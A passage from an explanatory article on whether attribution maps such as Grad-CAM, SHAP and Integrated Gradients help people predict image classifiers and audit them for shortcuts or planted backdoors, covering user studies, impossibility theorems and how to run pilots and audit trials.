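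The experiment also had no group without heatmaps. People at the 70 per cent level may have done badly because the heatmap gave them too little information, or because it drew their attention to the wrong part of the curve. The simulated classifier always followed the correct rule, so the experiment can't show what happens when a faithful map reveals that a classifier relies on something it shouldn't.

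### A large gain in faithfulness on bird photographs

With photographs, the nearest equivalent is a comparison between methods whose faithfulness differs widely. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) reports one from a pilot study. Its classifier, IsoPartFormer, divides a bird into parts and processes each one separately, so the evidence it reports for the head can't come from the tail. Faithfulness in the study is the rank correlation between each part's reported importance and the effect of removing that part.

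They showed 33 people explanations from IsoPartFormer, two other part-based classifiers, and Grad-CAM. In one task, participants saw four explanations, each for a different species, and picked the one they thought belonged to the true species. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The same choices show how often people picked the network's own answer. In the other task, participants saw one explanation and judged whether the network's answer, which was hidden from them, was right. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

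| Explanation | Faithfulness | True species picked (%) | Network's answer picked (%) | Judged correctness rightly (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IsoPartFormer | 0.94 | 43.4 | 51.5 | 53.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 0.34 | 25.3 | 33.3 | 50.8 |
| ProtoViT | 0.11 | 39.4 | 46.5 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | Not measured | 40.4 | 38.4 | 64.6 |

IsoPartFormer was far more faithful than ProtoViT, but its 4-point lead when participants picked the true species could easily be due to chance (p = 0.65), as could its lead over Grad-CAM (p = 0.81). Participants did worst with PDiscoFormer, the second most faithful of the three methods that had a faithfulness score. They did best with Grad-CAM when they had to judge whether the network was right.

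Picking the network's answer is the closest task here to forward simulation, and IsoPartFormer's lead over Grad-CAM was larger on it, at 13 points. Tomczyk and colleagues don't report a significance test for that lead. Each method had only 99 answers per task, and the 95 per cent interval for IsoPartFormer's 43.4 per cent runs from 33 to 53, so the pilot could have been too small to detect a useful advantage. The explanations also looked very different, since IsoPartFormer and ProtoViT show matching parts from training images and Grad-CAM shows only a heatmap. A larger follow-up study is under way.

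### Running a small pilot

Neither a benchmark nor someone else's user study can show whether attribution maps will help a particular group of people with a particular classifier. A small forward-simulation pilot can at least detect a large benefit. Most of the design below comes from Colin and colleagues, with some practical advice from Alqaraawi and colleagues.

1. Check the maps before involving people. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a research seminar on evaluating explanations, recommend testing fidelity first. A method that can't beat a dummy map on a suitable metric isn't worth a user study.
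2. Choose two classes that the classifier confuses, and pick photographs so that half of its answers are wrong. In Alqaraawi and colleagues' early trials, people got lost when the class kept changing. They also found photographs with very high class scores too easy to predict, and those near the decision threshold almost impossible.
3. Set up four groups and assign people at random. One sees no maps, one sees dummy maps, and the other two see maps from the two candidate methods. Nobody should take part in more than one group, because they would carry over what they had learned.
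4. Present all maps in the same colours over an equally visible photograph. A good dummy map is a candidate method's own map for a different photograph. If the two methods' maps look very different, each needs its own dummy group.
5. Run three sessions. In each, show five photographs with the classifier's answers and the maps, then ask for predictions on seven new photographs without either. Leave the examples within reach during the test, so that it doesn't depend on memory.
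6. Count a prediction as correct if it matches the classifier's answer, whether or not that answer is true.
7. At the end, ask people to describe what the classifier relies on and to rate how well they understand it. Stumpf and colleagues advise comparing such ratings with measured understanding, to find out whether people are overconfident.

Hiding the maps during the test prevents a leak. If a method coloured every "husky" map red and every "wolf" map blue, people could read the answer from the colour and get a perfect score without learning anything about the classifier. Baer and colleagues could leave their heatmaps visible only because the position of the heatmap had nothing to do with the answer. (They describe Colin and colleagues' participants as predicting from the maps, but the original paper states that the test phase had none.)

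The pilot can detect smaller gains if its groups are larger. Baer and colleagues planned for a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points between people. At that spread, a pilot with 30 people per group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of about 11 points with a one-sided test. That would probably be enough to detect a gain like the one from Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves, where average accuracy rose from 62 to 82 per cent. Detecting a gain of 5.6 points, like the one Alqaraawi and colleagues found, would need about 120 people per group. Colin and colleagues paid about $50 to test one method on one task, so four groups of 30 would cost roughly $200 at their rates.

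The analysis should treat each person as one observation, because 21 answers from the same person aren't independent. Tomczyk and colleagues did this by resampling whole participants when they calculated their intervals. Different participants should also see different sets of photographs, or the result may apply only to the 21 that everyone saw. Reporting the gain in percentage points next to the usefulness ratio helps, because if people already predict 80 per cent of the answers without maps, even perfect maps can't raise the ratio above 1.25.

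The two control groups make the result easier to interpret.

| Result | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Real maps beat both no maps and dummy maps | The content of the maps helps people |
| Real and dummy maps both beat no maps | Any highlighting makes people look more carefully |
| Real maps match no maps, and dummy maps do worse | Wrong maps mislead people, but correct ones add little |
| All groups do about the same | The maps don't help, the task is too easy or too hard, or the groups are too small |

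The pilot can also test the benchmark by adding a group that sees the better method's maps moved by a known distance, much as Baer and colleagues moved their heatmaps. The maps still look the same, but their benchmark score should drop. If people predict the classifier just as well with the moved maps, and the groups are large enough to rule out a meaningful loss, then a benchmark gap the size of that drop is no reason to prefer one method over another for these users.

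## Whether better scores help an auditor find faults in a classifier

An auditor usually wants to know whether a classifier relies on something it shouldn't, such as a hospital's mark in the corner of an X-ray. To study this, researchers plant a fault in a network and check whether attribution maps reveal it. They can also use planted features to score maps automatically, but an audit succeeds only if someone notices the fault and doesn't report the same fault in a network that lacks it.

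### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird in a dataset onto a photograph of sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images could tell sky from bamboo 97 per cent of the time with no animal in the picture, so it had learned to use the background as a shortcut.

One study compared maps from 15 attribution methods with a mask that was bright on the background and dark on the animal. It measured the match using SSIM, a visual similarity index also used in randomisation tests. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but SmoothGrad-Squared scored 0.06 and VarGrad 0.08. A second mask weighted the background by each method's own map of the background without the animal. With that mask, every method scored at least 0.78, with VarGrad first and SmoothGrad-Squared second.

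These are the two methods that clearly beat a random order on ROAR, so an auditor choosing by ROAR would have picked either the two best methods for this fault or the two worst, depending on the mask. Their ranking probably depends on the mask because both methods leave most of the map dark. Such a map looks different from an evenly bright background but very similar to another map from the same method.

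Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the network's labels and maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the network, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| Network | Gradient saliency | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
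| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Ratings for the network with the background shortcut varied widely, and some people still recommended it, although most said that the maps didn't highlight what they had expected. With Integrated Gradients, the median rating was the same for the faulty network as for the sound one. People rejected the network trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong. The maps would have helped little, since networks trained with the right and the wrong label for an image gave similar maps for it. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people might rely less on the labels when they can't judge the answer themselves.

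### Faults that nobody has pointed out

The testers in that study could see sky or bamboo in every picture. Auditors often don't know which feature to look for, and the images they inspect may not contain it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined these situations separately. They added three shortcuts to X-rays of hands and knees and to photographs of dogs: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each shortcut appeared with only one class.

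They tested for the fault by adding the shortcut to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counting how many switched to the shortcut's class. They considered a network faulty if more than 85 per cent switched and clean if fewer than 10 per cent did.

For the tag, they then compared maps of tagged images with a mask that marked only the tag. The table gives the average SSIM between the maps and the mask, which should be high for the faulty network and low for the clean one.

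| Images and network | Gradient saliency | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hands, faulty | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, clean | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees, faulty | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees, clean | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, faulty | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, clean | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

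Guided Backpropagation has the highest value in every row, for both detection and false alarms. A benchmark that scored only the faulty networks would rank it clearly first. But an auditor needs a gap between the values for faulty and normal networks, and that gap is small for every method, at most 0.21 on hands and 0.13 on knees. On dogs, the gradient saliency maps matched the tag slightly better when the network did not rely on it.

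SSIM can't give a detection rate, because it compares whole pictures and two mostly dark pictures look alike. The false alarms are still plausible. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that maps respond more to how conspicuous a feature is than to how much information it carries about the class. The paper uses this to question a famous success, in which LRP maps for a classifier of horses and cars highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark did correlate with one of the classes, but a map might have highlighted it anyway. Only a comparison with a clean network trained for the same task could settle that.

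When the auditor has only images without the tag, no map can highlight it, so the maps could reveal the fault only by looking odd in some other way. On such images, the similarity between the faulty and the clean network's maps was 0.64 to 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation and 0.32 to 0.42 with the other methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods would alert an auditor. The lower figures support this less well than the researchers suggest, because by their own rule of thumb 0.2 to 0.4 is only weak similarity, so the maps did differ. But maps from two clean networks might differ just as much, and an auditor with a single network has nothing to compare it with.

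Every method failed on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. The methods will probably also fail on other faults that have no particular location in the image, such as a hip fracture classifier's reliance on the type of scanner, an example Adebayo and colleagues mention.

Their user study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Only some knew which shortcuts to look for. Without maps, the median recommendation for a faulty network was 4 out of 5, whether or not participants knew the possible shortcuts. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3 in both groups, so the maps made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the network. The only group with a median below 3 knew the possible shortcuts and used TCAV, which isn't an attribution method. In TCAV the user supplies example images of a concept, such as stripes, and the method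 estimates whether more of that concept inside the network would raise the class score.

### Image or caption

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They also tested whether people can tell from attribution maps whether a network relies on a picture or on the caption written on it. They wrote captions such as "cab" on photographs of cabs, zebras and cucumbers. In one training set the captions were always right, and in others some or all of them were random words. To find out which each network relied on, they removed the captions and measured its accuracy. If it still did well, it had relied mainly on the picture.

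Fifty online workers then looked at maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad for one of two networks, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to that network. They gave the higher rating to the one that mattered more 52 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. For cabs, the picture mattered more to both networks, but workers thought the caption mattered more to one network and saw no difference for the other. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

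The workers made 300 judgements, six each. Even if every judgement counts as independent, the 95 per cent interval around 52 per cent runs from about 46 to 58. A small benefit is possible, but not one that an auditor could depend on. Whenever one of the two methods conveyed the right answer, the other did not, so running both would have given the workers contradictory answers. Kim and colleagues had an interest in the result because they were proposing TCAV as the alternative. Been Kim also co-wrote both fault studies by Adebayo and colleagues, so these experiments aren't fully independent of one another.

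### Newer methods for shortcuts and backdoors

Later work has mostly stopped asking people to judge maps one at a time. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up the attribution within meaningful segments of each image and tabulates the totals across many images. The tables revealed a shortcut that barely affected accuracy. This is a good argument for using maps in audits, because an ordinary accuracy test could have missed the fault.

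*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides every image into the same blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution, and uses a permutation test to compare the rankings of three models across the dataset. A statistical test can limit false alarms in a way that looking at maps can't. But fixed blocks are better suited to a shortcut that stays in one place, such as a hospital tag that is always in the same corner, than to one that moves. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) makes this objection to an earlier approach that pools maps over a dataset, and instead groups images by where the evidence of the shortcut appears.

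Neither approach helps when a classifier errs because something is missing from the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network had learned to rely on a red patch planted in the training images. It misclassified a sheep without the patch as a cow, and Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. Another technique, which traces a prediction back to influential training images, found a training photograph of a sheep and showed that the patch in it had driven the prediction.

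An attacker who plants a backdoor in a network creates the same difficulty on purpose. The network behaves normally until a trigger, such as a small sticker, appears in the image. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) shows Grad-CAM maps shifting from the object to the trigger, but its example uses images that already contain the trigger. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a way around this problem. Researchers compute maps for many networks known to be clean or backdoored, train a second classifier to tell the two groups apart, and test it on new networks. The report warns that this approach may not work for tasks such as object detection, where triggers usually leave no clear trace in the maps.

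These studies show that maps can help find faults, but not whether the method with the best benchmark score finds the most. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) compared benchmark performance with fault-finding, using a planted shortcut. It reports that a smoothed and squared version of Integrated Gradients beat the ordinary version on the paper's own faithfulness test and was also more promising for revealing the shortcut. This result supports the use of benchmarks, but the metric's developers ran the comparison, and with two methods and one planted fault, the benchmark and fault-finding results could easily agree by chance.

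### Agreement with radiologists

In medicine, auditors often compare maps with what an expert would mark. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) makes this comparison for seven attribution methods and ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group outlined it again. The researchers then measured how closely the maps and the second group's outlines matched those of the first two radiologists.

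Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods. Still, its overlap with the outlines was on average 27 per cent worse than the second group's, and its highest pixel landed inside the outline 29 per cent less often than the point the second group chose. The gap was largest for small findings and complicated shapes, as expected with such a coarse map. The network was excellent at recognising support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, but the map's highest pixel fell on the device only 36 per cent of the time.

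Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the last result is due to a fault in the Grad-CAM map or in the network. The radiologists marked where the finding is visible, but nobody established which parts of the image the network used. If a network recognises a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors insert to treat it, a faithful map can lose points on any localisation metric for missing the collapsed area. But if the drain lies inside the radiologists' outline, a coarse map of it may score well, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that the network uses the lung itself.

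*Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* cites the match between Grad-CAM maps and known signs of cancer as "compelling evidence" that its network doesn't rely on spurious artefacts. The maps' average overlap score with the experts' masks was 0.08, which means that two regions of the same size would share about 15 per cent of their area, and even a much higher score would not have ruled out a shortcut.

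### One attribution, two opposite networks

The experiments don't show whether a better method could answer an auditor's questions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large family of methods can't answer some questions. The theorem covers methods that are both complete (their values add up to the change in output from the reference) and linear. When the output is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, a linear method gives each feature the value it would get if its function were the whole network. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

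A case with one feature shows the problem. Let x be the strength of a watermark, with 0 for no watermark and 1 for the image under audit. Two networks respond to it as follows:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 4x up to x = ½, and 3 − 2x after that

Both outputs go from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, but g rises to 2 at x = 0.5 and then falls. A complete method must attribute the whole change to the only feature, so the attribution is 1 for both networks. Integrated Gradients gets this result by averaging the slopes, which gives 1 for f and ½ · 4 + ½ · (−2) = 1 for g. At the actual input, however, the slope is 1 for f and −2 for g. If the watermark becomes 10 per cent stronger, f rises to 1.1 and g falls to 0.8.

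An auditor who sees only the attribution can't tell whether the network is f or g. Suppose the auditor answers "a stronger watermark raises the score" with probability t whenever the attribution is 1. The answer is right for f with probability t and for g with probability 1 − t. These probabilities add up to 1 whatever t is, the same total as for a coin toss.

The theorem extends this to networks with many features. For almost any behaviour near the input and any attribution, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a network that has both, because the function can bend as needed farther away. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough. Therefore, for any rule that uses only the attribution,

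sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly clearing a network when it is absent. The reverse problem also exists, since two networks can behave identically near the input and get different attributions.

How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. The theorem concerns changes close to the input, in a range that doesn't include the reference. If the auditor wants to know what happens when the watermark disappears completely, the attribution of 1 is right for both f and g. When several features interact, as in the example of the dog's two ears, the attribution isn't guaranteed to be right even for complete removal.

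The theorem also doesn't cover every method. Gradient saliency distinguishes f from g if it keeps the sign, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients are reliable for small enough changes. Grad-CAM and LIME don't generally have both properties the theorem assumes, so it doesn't establish whether they are reliable.

Finally, sensitivity and specificity here refer to the worst network in the class, and training might rarely produce anything like g. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore examined a very simple family of functions, axⁿ − x with a random value of a. They showed that, under certain conditions, a complete and linear method gets the sign of the slope wrong between 25 and 50 per cent of the time.

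They also tested trained networks on three collections of small images. In each test, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and LIME did little better than guessing how the output would respond when one pixel changed by at most 10 per cent of its range. Few auditors need to know that, and the result is little evidence of how the methods would handle a tag or a background that covers thousands of pixels.

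### Querying the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the task precisely and then query the network itself. To find out whether a feature matters, the auditor changes it many times at random and watches the output. If the feature can move by δ, the smallest change in output that matters is ε, and the output never changes faster than L times the input, n queries give

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

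with no false alarms. For δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, each query misses with probability 0.6, so five queries detect the dependence 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92 per cent of the time. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features. For the ten pixels of a small watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90 per cent.

That figure covers every way in which ten pixels could matter, but an auditor who suspects a particular tag can paste it onto 200 images and count how many predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues used this method in 2022 to confirm that their networks were faulty, and Kim and colleagues removed captions for the same reason. Both groups used the results of these direct tests as the correct answer when judging the maps. A map adds little once the auditor can name the fault and edit it into or out of an image.

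Queries have problems too. They test only what someone thought of testing. Removing snow from a photograph means filling in the gap, which raises the same difficulties as a deletion test. Adding a tag is easier, but the auditor should also test a plain patch of the same size, because any object in the corner might change the network's output.

Maps may still be worth making to suggest possible faults. If the auditor follows up every suspicious region with a direct query, a false alarm takes only a few minutes to rule out, and the most useful method is the one whose maps include the real fault among a handful of candidates. Sensitivity therefore matters more than specificity for this auditor. An auditor who has to reach a verdict from the maps alone needs both, so a single benchmark ranking can't suit the two auditors.

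### When the network changes

Companies retrain their classifiers, so an auditor may want a conclusion that still holds after retraining. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (May 2026) proved that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear (strongly correlated). A stable ranking survives retraining, and a complete one puts every pair of features in order. Completeness in this sense is unrelated to the sum rule of the same name in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.

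To prove this, suppose snow and bare trees almost always appear together in photographs of wolves. One training run produces a network that relies more on the snow, and another produces an equally accurate network that relies more on the trees. A faithful ranking puts snow first for one network and trees first for the other. A stable ranking has to be the same for both, so it is wrong about one of them. The only way to avoid this error is to rank the two features as tied, which makes the ranking incomplete.

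Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties where the order keeps changing. This helps a researcher learn what such models tend to use, but it is unsuitable for auditing one deployed classifier. If that network relies on snow, an average over 25 other networks could hide that reliance. The auditor needs an explanation that is faithful to the deployed network, and should repeat the audit after retraining.

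Maps can also differ between networks of different designs. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (April 2026), Re Depaolini and Hasson trained six types of network to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. These networks predict a rating rather than a class, but the maps work the same way. Barlow Twins and DenseNet161 were the most accurate, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.63 with the human ratings. Across the six designs, Grad-CAM maps of the same image agreed only moderately, and maps made by masking patches had correlations near zero for nearly every pair of designs.

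Within one design, Grad-CAM maps were much more consistent, with average correlations between 0.78 and 0.99 over ten training runs. These figures probably overstate how stable the maps are, because the researchers retrained only the last few layers of each network.

Maps from different networks can disagree and still be accurate, since the networks may use different evidence. Two of the six networks, both VGGs, predicted authenticity almost entirely from image quality. Their Grad-CAM maps looked different from the others', but the maps didn't show why. Re Depaolini and Hasson found the shortcut by comparing the predictions with separate human ratings of quality. After they controlled for quality, the VGG networks' predictions had almost no correlation with authenticity. An auditor with labels for a suspected shortcut can run the same check without any map.

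### Running an audit trial

A trial with planted faults can show an auditor which attribution method will reveal the faults that concern them, which no published result can do. The trial must also include networks without faults and count both missed faults and false alarms.

1. List the faults that are likely in this application and plant each one in several networks. Include at least one without a fixed place, such as blur or a colour cast, and make some of the shortcuts weak.
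2. Train a clean partner for each faulty network on images in which the tag or background is equally common in every class. The partner has then seen the feature but gains nothing by using it.
3. Confirm by direct query that the faulty networks use the shortcut and the clean ones don't. The cut-offs of 85 and 10 per cent are a reasonable start, but weak shortcuts need a lower one.
4. Assign reviewers at random to one attribution method each. Give one further group only the predictions and another dummy maps.
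5. Show images with and without the shortcut, in the proportion an auditor would meet. Tell half of each group which faults are possible.
6. Ask whether the network is faulty and what it relies on. Count a detection only if the reviewer names the right feature, and count any accusation against a clean network as a false alarm.
7. Run the benchmark on the same networks, so that its ranking of the methods can be compared with the trial's.

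Suppose that two methods produce the following results with 20 faulty and 20 clean networks.

| | Faults detected | False alarms | Sensitivity + specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method A | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 |
| Method B | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 |

Method A finds more faults than method B, but it also raises more false alarms, which matter more when faults are rare. Among 100 networks of which 10 are faulty, A would flag 8 faulty networks and 45 clean ones, so only 15 per cent of its alarms would be right. B would flag 6 faulty networks and 9 clean ones, so 40 per cent of its alarms would be right. An auditor who can check each alarm quickly may still prefer A, but one whose alarm stops a hospital from using a classifier will probably prefer B.

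The sample size is the number of networks, because a hundred images from one network test only one fault. With 20 faulty networks, a detection rate of 80 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 58 to 92 per cent, so a trial of this size can eliminate a useless method but can't reliably separate two good ones. Auditors who can't obtain that many networks should instead query the classifier directly for the faults they already suspect.
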